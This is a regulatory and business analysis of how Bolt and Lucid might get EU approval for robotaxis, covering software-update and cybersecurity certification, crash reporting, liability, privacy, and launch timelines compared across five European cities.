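A city cannot use these powers just to keep Bolt out. If it refused planning permission for a depot because it disliked robotaxis, Bolt could go to court and would have a good chance of winning. But a city does not have to provide its own land or paint new bays, so it can offer both in return for a good emergency plan. Bolt should want such a plan anyway, because blocking one fire engine could harm the service more than months of slow permits.

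German cities have less need to bargain for data because the Passenger Transport Act requires taxi, hire-car and pooled services to report where their cars are available, how heavily people use them and what riders actually pay. Cities can obtain the data in anonymised form to plan traffic.

### Taxis, buses and ride-hailing

Barcelona's taxi drivers work under fixed fares, limited licences and a duty to serve everyone, including people with reduced mobility. They argue that it is unfair for rivals without those duties to take the most profitable trips, and that the remaining service will get worse if they do. The EU judges did not dispute that access matters, but pointed out that capping private-hire cars does not in itself make taxis safer or more accessible. A city that wants more wheelchair-accessible cars would do better to require or subsidise them.

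The private-hire side argued that its cars reduce the use of private cars, park off the street and offer apps that blind people can use. Neither Barcelona nor the Spanish government rebutted these arguments in court. The unrebutted arguments were enough to defeat the ratio, but they don't prove that a large European fleet would reduce private car use, because nobody yet knows how many of its riders would otherwise drive and how many would take the bus.

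In Germany the dispute is mostly over hire cars' duty to return to base. The municipal association DStGB (2020) thought the duty too weak. It argued that apps in dense areas can supply orders so quickly that the cars hardly ever have to return, so authorities should be able to refuse taxi-like hire cars on the same grounds as they refuse pooled services. Wirfahren, which represents hire-car companies with more than 45,000 drivers, wants parliament to abolish the duty. Its members might later regret abolition, because a company with thousands of robotaxis would gain at least as much from it as they would.

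HÄRTING's *Unequal treatment of car hire companies compared to taxi companies is inadmissible* argues that the duty breaks EU law if its only purpose is to protect the taxi trade. That follows fairly naturally from the Barcelona ruling. Defenders would have to show that the duty helps traffic, which is hard to do for a rule that sends empty cars across town. The duty makes some sense for human drivers, who might otherwise wait outside a station and take illegal street hails, but a robotaxi can be designed not to accept them. A limit on empty kilometres, which officials could check in the logs, would address congestion more directly.

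Transit operators could lose riders on short city trips but gain them if robotaxis bring people to outlying stations. Eurocities, a network of large cities, wants automated services to work with public transport and be part of each city's mobility plan, according to PAVE's *Making Automated Mobility Work for Cities and People in Europe* (2026). This is reasonable for publicly funded services, but it leaves open the harder question of what happens when riders prefer a private robotaxi to the bus.

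### What cities told the Commission

In June 2026 the European Commission launched Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) to help cities move from scattered pilots to large Level 4 services. Connected Automated Driving's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* (2026) lists robotaxis as one of the programme's three areas, alongside public-transport shuttles and more advanced point-to-point driving. City-led partnerships had until 20 October to express interest.

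ADACities received 39 expressions of interest, according to the European Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*, published on 4 December. Some partnerships have already run automated passenger services, while others are still preparing routes and test conditions. Many want the vehicles to complement existing public transport, with fares, accessibility and reliable connections mattering as much as how well they drive.

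The applicants said that technical and operational readiness varies, and that a regular service needs the right authorisations and workable arrangements with transport operators. They also said that differing national approval procedures complicate deployment, especially across borders, and they worry about how to pay for a service after the test phase.

Bolt could help with funding, because it wants to own its cars and earn its income from fares. But the trips that pay best are likely to be in busy central districts, where public transport is already good, and many cities will want the cars in the suburbs. A city could ask Bolt to serve both areas and pay for the suburban service.

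The expressions of interest do not grant permission to operate. The Commission will use them to plan its next steps. Cities and their partners can apply for a related EU research grant until 16 February 2027, whether or not they answered the first call. For Bolt, the 39 partnerships are mainly useful for identifying cities where officials are likely to agree to a meeting.

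## Keeping the approvals: updates, incident reports, security and insurance

Once Bolt can sell rides in a city, it and Lucid have to keep their permissions. A software update can change the cars so that their approval no longer covers them, and a missed crash report or a cancelled insurance policy can stop the service even if the cars drive well.

### When an update needs approval

The EU's ADS regulation requires Lucid to follow UN Regulation No 156 on software updates. According to Glama's online copy, *UN Regulation No. 156*, Lucid assesses updates itself, using a process that an approval authority has audited, and no authority has to check every update. For each one, Lucid must determine whether it changes anything in the approval documents, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. It must keep a record of the answers for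 inspection.

If nothing relevant changes, Lucid can send the update. Otherwise, Lucid must go to the authority that approved the car. Under Regulation 2018/858, the authority issues a *revision* if only the paperwork changes and an *extension* if the update needs new tests or the certificate itself changes. A large enough change requires a new approval. The driving software has an identification number, which Lucid must change whenever an update leads to an extension or a new approval. Inspectors can read this number, or the software versions it stands for, through the car's diagnostic port.

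A fix to the music controls needs no approval, while an update that lets the car drive in snow clearly does. Retraining Alpamayo's neural networks is harder to classify, because training on new footage can change how the car behaves in situations nobody meant to alter. For example, an update that improves how the car handles roundabouts might make it brake slightly later for cyclists. On a strict reading, the old test results may no longer apply to the car after any retraining.

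Suppose Nvidia issues a release every three weeks, or about 17 a year, and an extension takes two months. If every release needed an extension, about three would be waiting at any time, and the cars' software would always be at least two months old. Lucid would more likely group changes in driving behaviour into three or four approved releases a year and send smaller fixes in between.

That schedule would be too slow for an urgent safety fix. Lucid and its authority could agree in advance on a set of tests that every retrained version must pass, and the authority could repeat a sample of them. This would also reduce Lucid's temptation to call a change minor to avoid the wait.

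### Updating cars already on the road

If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to restore the old software or enter a safe state. The car must have enough battery charge before the update starts, and it must be impossible to drive during any update that would make driving unsafe. Lucid must also explain the update to the "vehicle user" beforehand. That term includes a fleet manager's employees, so Lucid can inform Bolt instead of the riders.

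Some updates will need work at the depot. If a sensor needs recalibrating afterwards, a person with the right skills must be present or in control of the process. At 20 minutes a car, recalibrating 1,000 cars would take 333 working hours.

Even if an update is approved, national law may not allow it on a car that is already registered. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, called on countries to harmonise their registration laws on such updates. A newer version of the UN regulation covers updates to registered cars, but the carmaker must give an identification number to each approved system it plans to update, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a summary of a UN working paper. Lucid should therefore plan for updates to the brakes and steering as well as the ADS.

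### A worked example: adding the motorway

Suppose Bolt's Lucids serve Madrid's streets at up to 50 km/h, and Bolt wants to add motorways at up to 120 km/h to sell airport rides. Lucid would need an extension, because the ADS certificate records the ODD and the maximum speed. Lucid could build the motorway function into new cars and leave it switched off, but would have to declare the function and show that it met the rules before anyone used it.

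The European Commission's regulation sets tests for this. The car must join a motorway with a motorcycle approaching from behind, and again with a line of vehicles alongside. It must cope with a vehicle or obstacle blocking its exit. If the ODD includes toll stations, it must choose an open gate. Lucid would also have to repeat some of the city tests, such as avoiding a stationary car, because those tests cover speeds up to the system's maximum.

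The higher speed makes those tests much harder. Under the regulation's braking figures for vehicles that cut in, a car needs 19.5 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 101 metres from 120 km/h, so the sensors must recognise a broken-down car at more than five times the distance. A gentler stop at 4 m/s², the normal limit when the car heads for a minimal risk condition, takes more than eight seconds and 139 metres from 120 km/h. Stopping in a traffic lane is also far more dangerous on a motorway, so Lucid would have to show that a faulty car could still reach a hard shoulder or an exit whenever possible.

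Bolt would also need national permission for the new roads, which in Spain means applying to the DGT again. Preparing that application alongside Lucid's would make sense, because airport rides could start only once both were approved.

### The cybersecurity certificate

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires Lucid to have a certified *cyber security management system*, a set of processes for finding, assessing and fixing security weaknesses. The certificate lasts for up to three years. At least once a year, Lucid must report any new attacks to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. Lucid must keep managing these risks until the last car of the type has left the road.

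The regulation lists threats that Lucid must consider, including employees' abuse of their server access, theft of the keys used to sign updates, and false satellite-positioning signals. Servers are a particular concern for a robotaxi company because an intruder might be able to reach every car at once. Lucid must also manage risks from its suppliers, so it will need security information from Nvidia and from Bolt's control room.

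Together with the safety management certificate, Lucid has three certificates to renew, and the consequences of letting them expire differ.

| Certificate | Longest validity | If it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | 3 years | The authority can withdraw the ADS approval if Lucid no longer meets its conditions |
| Cybersecurity management | 3 years | The authority can withdraw the cybersecurity approval on the same grounds |
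| Software update management | 3 years | Existing approvals stay valid, but Lucid needs a certificate for a new one |

These rules may change. In May 2026 a UN working group reviewed proposals on the continued validity of approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), would stop an authority from approving a car if a different authority had issued the cybersecurity or update certificate, so Lucid would be safest getting the certificates and approvals from the same authority. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that ISO 21434 closely matches the cybersecurity rules, so Lucid can base its processes on existing engineering standards.

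If Lucid failed financially, Bolt would own working cars but have no manufacturer to renew the certificates, report attacks or sign updates. Bolt should therefore insist on a contract that gives it, or another qualified company, access to the code, keys and documents if Lucid can no longer support the cars.

### American and Chinese technology

The EU has no equivalent to the US ban on Chinese and Russian driving software in new connected cars, which starts with the 2027 model year. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers high-risk in critical sectors, and the Commission named connected and automated vehicles among the areas of concern. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

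Lucid and Nvidia are both American, so such a law would probably not affect their software unless relations with the US became much worse. Chinese parts are a greater risk. If the EU restricted a Chinese company that made one of the car's sensors, Lucid would have to replace the sensor and have the authority reassess the system. Bolt's project with Pony.ai in Luxembourg is more exposed because the driving software is Chinese.

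### Reporting a crash

The European Commission's ADS regulation requires Lucid, as the manufacturer, to report safety problems to the Commission, approval authorities, and the authorities that monitor cars on the market.

| Deadline | What Lucid must report |
|---|---|
| Without delay | A collision with the ADS engaged in which someone needs medical help, an airbag goes off or the damage exceeds a threshold |
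| Within one month | Problems Lucid must fix, including serious collisions, driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a minimal risk condition |
| Every year | All of these, plus matters such as lost connections, cyber incidents, misuse by riders, repair problems and tampering |

Lucid's duty to report a collision doesn't depend on who caused it. If a van hits a Lucid waiting at a red light and a rider needs treatment for a neck injury, Lucid must report it "without delay". The regulation doesn't set a deadline in hours or a minimum level of damage. Bolt's control room will usually hear about a crash first, so the companies need a contract that requires Bolt to tell Lucid within minutes.

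If 25,000 cars each drove 300 km a day, they would cover 7.5 million kilometres daily. At one reportable collision per million kilometres, Lucid would send seven or eight urgent reports a day. An authority could not investigate all of these in depth, so it would need software and staff to find patterns. In the annual report, Lucid gives figures per hour or kilometre and must show that the cars perform as well as it claimed before approval.

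This system relies heavily on the manufacturer's own account, although authorities can demand the supporting data. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an EU-funded project described safety assessment of automated cars in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Europe therefore requires manufacturers to report but has not yet built much of the system needed to check their reports.

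The duties could also change before Bolt starts its service. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN body that writes vehicle rules adopted its own regulation on automated driving systems, No 185, in June 2026. If Lucid later used a UN approval, it would have to meet that regulation.

### Who can stop the cars

Under Regulation 2018/858, Lucid must fix a car that presents a serious risk or does not comply with its approval. If it fails to, the authority that granted the approval, or one in another member state, can restrict sales and registrations or order a recall. The Commission can order measures across the EU and fine a company up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. For 1,500 cars, the maximum would be €45 million.

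Lucid could carry out many recalls through software updates, perhaps overnight. But a recall order may not take a dangerous car off the road immediately. The authority that granted the operating permission is better placed to do that, and so is Bolt, which can stop its cars.

A company can lose its permission for misleading a regulator as well as for unsafe driving. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise unit dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Bolt and Lucid would do well to give investigators the full recording of any crash on the first day, even if it makes them look bad.

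### One collision in Munich

EU law requires motor insurance to cover at least €6.45 million per accident for injuries, or €1.3 million per injured person, plus €1.3 million for property damage. National law mostly decides who is liable, but the rules for defective products come from the EU. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will cover any Midsize that Lucid sells in Europe, but an older Lucid in the Madrid tests may fall under the 1985 rules.

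Suppose a Lucid in Munich turns right across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain come to €240,000.

Bolt is the car's keeper, and German law makes a keeper liable even if it did nothing wrong. The cyclist can claim directly from Bolt's insurer without explaining how Alpamayo works, and the insurer pays her in full if she did not contribute to the crash. German law limits this liability to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident when the ADS is driving, twice the usual limit. Bolt must also insure the technical supervisor.

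**Lucid.** The insurer can then usually take over the cyclist's rights and claim from Lucid if a defect caused the crash. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order Lucid to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if Lucid refuses. The court may also presume one if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so an update made without the required approval could count against Lucid years later. Lucid's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

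The directive treats software as a product, so Nvidia can also be liable if its code was defective and Lucid had agreed to put it in the car. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide it between themselves. Bolt could be liable too, because it is helping to tune the software and a court might decide that this makes it one of the manufacturers.

If the parties agree that software caused three-quarters of the harm and a sensor fault that Bolt's staff missed caused the rest, the insurer recovers €180,000 and bears the other €60,000. It will probably try to recoup the €60,000 through higher premiums. Bolt cannot use the directive to claim for its own damaged Lucid or for lost fares, so its contracts need to cover both.

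The car's log could be the deciding evidence in an injury claim. The ADS regulation recommends space for 2,500 entries, meant to last six months at about 14 entries a day. A busy robotaxi that recorded 30 a day would start overwriting the oldest after 83 days, but an injured person generally has three years to bring a product claim. Bolt should therefore copy the log after every collision, even if it looks minor.

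If Bolt's insurer cancelled its policy after a run of crashes and no other insurer offered cover, Bolt would also have to take the cars off the road, even if no court had yet ruled and every authority still considered them safe.

### Cameras in the cabin and on the street

Remote staff must be able to see into and around the car, but this rule does not let Bolt record and keep everything. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), faces and number plates are personal data, so Bolt needs a legal ground for each use. It cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, so for most street footage it would have to show that it has a legitimate interest, such as safe driving, and that people's privacy does not outweigh that interest.

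Nvidia announced a version of Hyperion with 14 cameras in 2025, so 25,000 cars with that version would carry 350,000 cameras. The GDPR would require Bolt to assess the privacy risks before it started, because the cars would monitor public places on a large scale. Bolt would also have to tell people about the cameras, limit who can see the footage and delete what it no longer needs. It may be worth keeping a clip of a crash for years, but hours of film of people walking past a clinic would be much harder to justify. If Nvidia wanted the footage for training, blurring faces would reduce the privacy risk.

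Cabin cameras need even more care. Live video is easy to justify when a rider calls for help, but constant sound recording would capture private conversations and do little for safety. If Bolt sent footage to Lucid or Nvidia in the US, it would also need a legal basis for the transfer.

Bolt's main data protection authority would probably be Estonia's, because its head office is in Tallinn. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A ban on processing personal data could hurt Bolt more, because the cars cannot drive without using their cameras. Bolt must normally report a data breach within 72 hours. If hackers stole cabin footage, Lucid might also have to report the attack under the cybersecurity rules.

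### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has little direct effect on Alpamayo when it drives a type-approved car, because most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to systems covered by the vehicle approval laws. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's main requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The amendments that the EU negotiated in 2026 mainly postpone duties for high-risk systems and leave cars under type-approval law. The Act is therefore likely to affect Lucid's driving system through later changes to the ADS regulation. It can apply directly to other AI in the service, such as a chatbot for riders.

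## How long approvals have taken for others, and what that means for Lucid and Bolt

By early December 2026, none of the robotaxi projects in Zagreb, Madrid, Hamburg, Munich and London had begun selling driverless rides to the general public. The time these projects have taken to get each permission suggests that Bolt could start selling such rides in Lucids around 2030, and that the EU's limit on registrations would begin to constrain it in about 2033.

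### The record in five cities

The dates below come from public announcements, because companies seldom say when they applied for a permit.

| Service | Announced | First tests | First paying passenger | First ride without a safety driver | Cars | Slowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb: Verne, Pony.ai, Uber | June 2024 | By November 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026, invited riders only | 10 in May 2026, 30 planned | Paid driverless rides, still pending |
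| Madrid: WeRide, Uber, AVOMO | June 2026 | Permit in September 2026 | Planned for late 2026 | No date | 20 in the first phase | Driverless service, still pending |
| Hamburg: MOIA | Project began October 2023 | With riders from July 2026 | None, rides are free | No date | 10 | Driverless service, still pending |
| Munich: Uber, Momenta | September 2025 | Permit in July 2026 | None, rides are free | No date | Small pilot | Driverless service, still pending |
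| London: Uber, Wayve | By September 2025 | Years earlier, by Wayve | September 2026, with a licensed driver | None by November 2026 | Small pilot | APS permit, still pending |

In every city, approval to remove the safety driver and sell rides to the public is the slowest to get. Permission to test with a safety driver came much sooner. In Madrid, it came within about three months of the announcement.

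### Zagreb

ANSA (2024) reported that Verne, which grew out of the Croatian carmaker Rimac, unveiled a two-seat robotaxi in June 2024 and planned to launch it in Zagreb in 2026. By the end of November 2025, it had built 60 prototypes and was testing its driving systems in the city, according to MarkLines' *Verne, Croatia completes production and testing of 60 verification prototypes*.

When paid rides began on 8 April 2026, however, passengers rode in an Arcfox Alpha T5, an existing Chinese electric car fitted with Pony.ai's software. Verne, Pony.ai and Uber had announced their partnership less than two weeks earlier (The Next Web, 2026). The first service area covered about 90 km², including the airport, according to *Pony.ai launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (Vimal, 2026). A month later, the service had ten cars, each with an operator on board, and served a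 selected group of customers, according to *Zagreb first in Europe to introduce robotaxi service, says AFP* (HINA, 2026).

*Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (Popa, 2026) reported that booking through the Uber app began in August and that the cars still had a safety operator. Browning dated the city's first fully autonomous public rides to that month, but the companies did not announce the first rides with nobody in the driver's seat until 10 September. These were tests for invited passengers on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport. By then, the fleet had driven more than 200,000 km and completed several thousand customer rides, according to Pony.ai's *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026).

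Verne had hoped to run without operators by the end of 2026, according to Total Croatia News' *Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service Rolls Out in Zagreb*. By October, Verne planned to carry its own employees first and open the driverless service to everyone in 2027, with 30 cars and more than 100 km of routes, according to Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026).

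Zagreb must also change one of its own rules before Verne can sell driverless rides. *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* (Antunović, 2026) reports that the city does not propose to confine the cars to particular streets or districts. Verne will therefore need at least nine months to get from its first paid ride to its first paid driverless ride, even though the national law is permissive, the city is willing and the software has already driven without operators in China.

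### Madrid

WeRide and Uber announced their Madrid service on 2 June 2026, according to Gasgoo's *WeRide Partners with Uber to Enter Spain* (2026), and had their permit 100 days later. They had presumably been talking to the DGT well before June, so 100 days is probably too short an estimate for a newcomer.

WeRide could also show the DGT its permits from eight other countries, including France and Belgium. In the company's statement, published by 新浪汽车 as *文远知行获西班牙首张L4级自动驾驶乘用车运营牌照 Robotaxi商业化服务年内上线* (2026), the partners said driverless rides would follow as the service met its operating targets, but gave no date.

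### Hamburg and Munich

Hamburg's project has been the slowest of the five, although Germany has had a law for driverless cars since 2021 and the carmaker, Volkswagen, is German. The publicly funded project, called Alike, began in October 2023, with Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA and the city's transport company, Hochbahn, running separate fleets. MOIA took its first registered passengers on 15 July 2026, according to trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). That was 33 months after the project began. MOIA started with five vehicles, according to Haberler's *Volkswagen'in Moia'sı Almanya'da Robotaksi Pilot Hizmetini Başlatıyor* (2026).

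By December more than 1,000 people could book rides, and MOIA and Hochbahn each had ten vehicles, all still with safety drivers. The project was due to end in October 2026, but Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* reports that it now runs until June 2027. Its original budget was €52 million, half of it federal money, or €2.6 million for each of the 20 vehicles. Volkswagen plans to start series production of the self-driving ID. Buzz in Hanover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

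Uber and the Chinese developer Momenta moved faster in Munich. They announced their tests in September 2025, and selected Uber customers took the first rides in November 2026, with a safety driver on board, according to *Robotaxis* (Dernbach, 2026). They spent most of those 14 months waiting for the KBA's testing permit. It came in July 2026 and covers the whole country, according to *Uber und Momenta starten Robotaxi-Pilot in München* (Schock, 2026), which relies on a Chinese trade site for these details. The rides are free and run between fixed stops in the north of the city.

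The two projects took very different amounts of time to reach a similar stage, in which registered users ride free with a safety driver in the vehicle. Neither shows how long a German state takes to approve an operating area for a regular driverless service.

### London

Engadget's *Uber and partner Momenta will start testing robotaxis in Europe next year* reported in September 2025 that Uber and Wayve were already planning London trials for 2026. They sold their first rides a year later, but with licensed private-hire drivers at the wheel. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, was aiming for the last quarter of 2026, and China Daily reported that Baidu would take part in London trials later in the year. No company had an APS permit at the start of November, so it looked as though Waymo would miss its target date for driverless rides.

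London is the clearest case of companies being ready before the authorities. Waymo and Baidu both run driverless services abroad and would hardly need years of further development to attempt one in London, but they must wait for regulations that ministers have yet to write.

### Bolt's own experience

Bolt's first partner for driverless cars was Stellantis. In December 2025 the two companies announced plans for trials in 2026 and production by 2029, according to S&P Global's *Stellantis and Bolt partner to develop Level 4 autonomous vehicles for Europe*. In June 2026 Pony.ai joined them, and they added the Luxembourg test programme, a "Living Lab" with a mid-size van.

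Bolt should learn in Luxembourg how to write a safety plan, train operators and deal with a stranded vehicle. Those skills also apply to Lucid's cars and could save Bolt several months in Madrid, because companies that have never run a driverless car tend to find out late what their control rooms lack.

Stellantis and Bolt allowed three to four years from announcement to production. The same interval from September 2026 would put Lucid's robotaxi into production between late 2029 and late 2030. Lucid's base car is further along than this timeline suggests, but Lucid lacks Stellantis's decades of experience building cars for Europe.

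If both plans hold, Bolt will introduce two driverless models at about the same time. It would have to train staff on both and take two sets of documents to each city. But the Stellantis vehicle would have its own yearly quota under the EU limit, and Bolt would have a vehicle to operate if Lucid ran late.

### Which steps can overlap

Bolt and Lucid can do a good deal of the work before the Midsize exists. Lucid can have its safety management audited and get its certificates for cybersecurity and software updates. Bolt can collect data in Madrid with older Lucids, lease depots, order grid connections, recruit control room staff and prepare its application for a passenger-transport licence. It can also talk to officials in the second city while it tests in the first. None of this requires an approved car. The grid connections may well take longer than some of the permits.

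The steps that involve the finished car have to happen in sequence. Lucid must decide where the sensors go before the approval tests, because moving them later would cast doubt on earlier results. Bolt and Nvidia must then stop changing the software for long enough to test one version thoroughly. An authority can review Bolt's plan for an operating area early, but it can hardly approve driverless operation before it knows what the ADS certificate allows.

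Removing the safety driver also takes time that adding staff cannot shorten. If rare failures still appear every few weeks, Bolt has to find them, Nvidia has to fix them, and the cars have to drive long enough to show that the fixes worked.

### Two schedules from the same starting point

Both schedules start from Lucid's current plan to launch the first Midsize in the second half of 2027, and they share every date up to the first paid driverless ride.

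| Step | Date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection in Madrid | 2027 | Bolt gets its test authorisation on time |
| First Midsize car | Second half of 2027 | Lucid does not delay it again |
| Test cars with the final sensors and computers | January 2028 | Lucid needs a few months to build them |
| Approval of the ADS | Mid-2029 | 18 months of testing and review |
| Operating permission and passenger licence | End of 2029 | Six months, with the files ready in advance |
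| First paid driverless rides | January 2030 | Bolt starts in one or two cities |

The critical step is approval of the automated driving system. None of the five cities provides a precedent for it, because their services run on national permissions, mostly for testing. The Dutch authority spent 18 months on Tesla's assisted-driving system, and Lucid's approval will probably take at least as long because its car has no driver.

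Bolt could carry passengers earlier with a safety driver, as the companies in Zagreb and Munich do. It might launch such a service in Madrid in late 2028, but each car would still need a safety driver, so a large fleet would make little sense before 2030.

For growth, suppose Bolt registers 300 cars in 2030, ten times the fleet Verne plans for Zagreb, and doubles its registrations every year. Without a limit, the total after *t* years is

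300 × (2^*t* − 1)

In the first schedule, the EU lifts the limit for robotaxis before Bolt's launch. Six years of doubling then give 300 × 63, or 18,900 cars, by the end of 2035. In the second, the limit stays at 1,500 cars a year for each vehicle type. The last column assumes that Lucid also builds a robotaxi with a different body and gets it approved by 2033.

| Cars registered by the end of | Limit lifted | Limit stays, one type | Limit stays, two types |
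|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2032 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2035 | 18,900 | 6,600 | 10,500 |
| Year the total reaches 25,000 | 2036 | 2048 | 2040 |

The schedules are identical until the end of 2032 because Bolt would not want more than 1,500 cars in any year before then. The Commission could therefore lift the limit several years late without reducing the number of cars Bolt gets.

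After approval, the critical step is the quota from 2033 onwards in the schedule with the limit, and opening cities in the schedule without it. At 1,000 cars per city, 18,900 cars need 19 cities, so Bolt would have to open about three a year from 2030 to 2035, each with its own operating permission, licence and depots. WeRide and Uber, which already run services together, are aiming for 15 cities worldwide by 2030.

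Annual doubling is also a generous assumption, because doubling gets harder as the fleet grows. MOIA went from five vehicles to ten in under five months, but Bolt would have to add 9,600 cars in 2035, nearly three times the 3,500 that Pony.ai wants in its global fleet by the end of 2026. To register 25,000 cars by the end of 2035, Bolt would have to multiply its yearly registrations by about 2.14 each year instead of 2.

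### Where the comparison may mislead

The companies in the five cities had several advantages that Lucid and Bolt lack. Most started with software that already worked elsewhere. Pony.ai had logged more than 100 million km of automated driving worldwide, over 40 million of them with nobody at the wheel. A test fleet of 200 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would need more than four and a half years to cover 100 million km. Momenta had a robotaxi service in Shanghai and driver-assistance software in 400,000 customers' cars before it came to Munich. Alpamayo has no comparable driverless record, although Nvidia can draw on simulation and data from other carmakers. The lack of such a record pushes Lucid's date later, perhaps by more than any other difference.

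The car also affects how long approval takes. Verne's own robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was still waiting for approval in August 2026 while the Arcfox carried passengers, according to *Zagreb piše zgodovino, toda volan mora za zdaj ostati*, a Slovenian news report. Verne had prototypes, local knowledge and political support, but still found it quicker to use another company's car. Lucid's Midsize is as new as Verne's design, so this also pushes the estimate later. If Lucid keeps the steering wheel, it avoids the worst of this delay.

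The small size of the fleets affects the later years more than the launch. An authority can supervise ten or 20 cars closely and accept some uncertainty, because it can easily stop the trial. A city that hardly notices 20 robotaxis will be concerned about 1,000, first about where they wait. The growth figures after 2030 are therefore more likely too high than too low.

Anyone who measures only from announcement to launch, and only for projects that launched, will expect approvals to come too quickly. Verne has worked on its service since 2019, five years before it unveiled a car, and projects that companies quietly dropped do not appear in the record.

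Other differences favour Lucid. The DGT and the KBA will have handled several robotaxi applications by 2029, so officials should review new ones faster than they did the first. Spain may have permanent rules by then. Lucid will probably also learn from its separate European plans with Uber and Nuro. Driving software is improving quickly, so Bolt and Nvidia may need fewer test kilometres than Pony.ai did.

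On balance, the differences make a later date more likely, mainly because of the software. January 2030 is nearer the early end of the plausible range than the middle. A year's delay would reduce registrations much more without the limit than with it. If Bolt started in 2031 and grew at the same rate, it would have registered 9,300 cars by the end of 2035 without the limit, about half as many as with a 2030 start. With the limit and one vehicle type, it would have registered 5,100 instead of 6,600. For a company that expects the limit to be lifted, getting approval early therefore matters far more than starting with a large fleet.

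### Where to start

Madrid is a sensible first choice. It is one of the EU's largest cities, snow is rare, the regional government is supportive, and Bolt will already have gathered its data there. Because the DGT has given WeRide a permit, officials will also have supervised a robotaxi fleet for more than a year by the time a finished Midsize arrives. The main risk is legal, because Spain still has to settle who counts as the driver and whether a private-hire licence can cover a car without one. If it has not done so by 2029, Bolt could have an approved Lucid but be unable to sell driverless rides anywhere in Spain.

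Bolt should therefore prepare for a German city at the same time. German law already allows regular driverless service, and Munich looks like the best city to choose. Schock reports that Uber, besides the Momenta pilot, has announced a Munich project with Autobrains and Nvidia, so local officials may know some of Nvidia's technology before Bolt applies. Munich's airport is outside the city but in the same state, so Bolt would deal with one state authority instead of the two it would face in Berlin. Hamburg has more experience, but Bolt would compete there with the city's own transport company and with MOIA. Munich's winters are harsher than Madrid's, so Bolt should plan to open in spring and leave snow out of the first ODD.

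Zagreb would be a useful place for a fleet of 30 to 50 cars. By 2030 the city should have several years' experience of driverless service, and Bolt's staff could learn to run one where the rules already work. Croatia's requirement for a local control room makes a small fleet expensive, though, and Verne will have a long lead. Bolt should go there only if approval looks slow in both Spain and Germany.

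Lucid and Bolt can hold off on launching in London and Paris until the cars have a track record. Service in London requires separate British approval, and France has yet to adapt its private-hire rules to driverless cars. Each city is large enough to take well over 1,000 cars, so Bolt should start talks with both by 2028, while it is still testing in Madrid.
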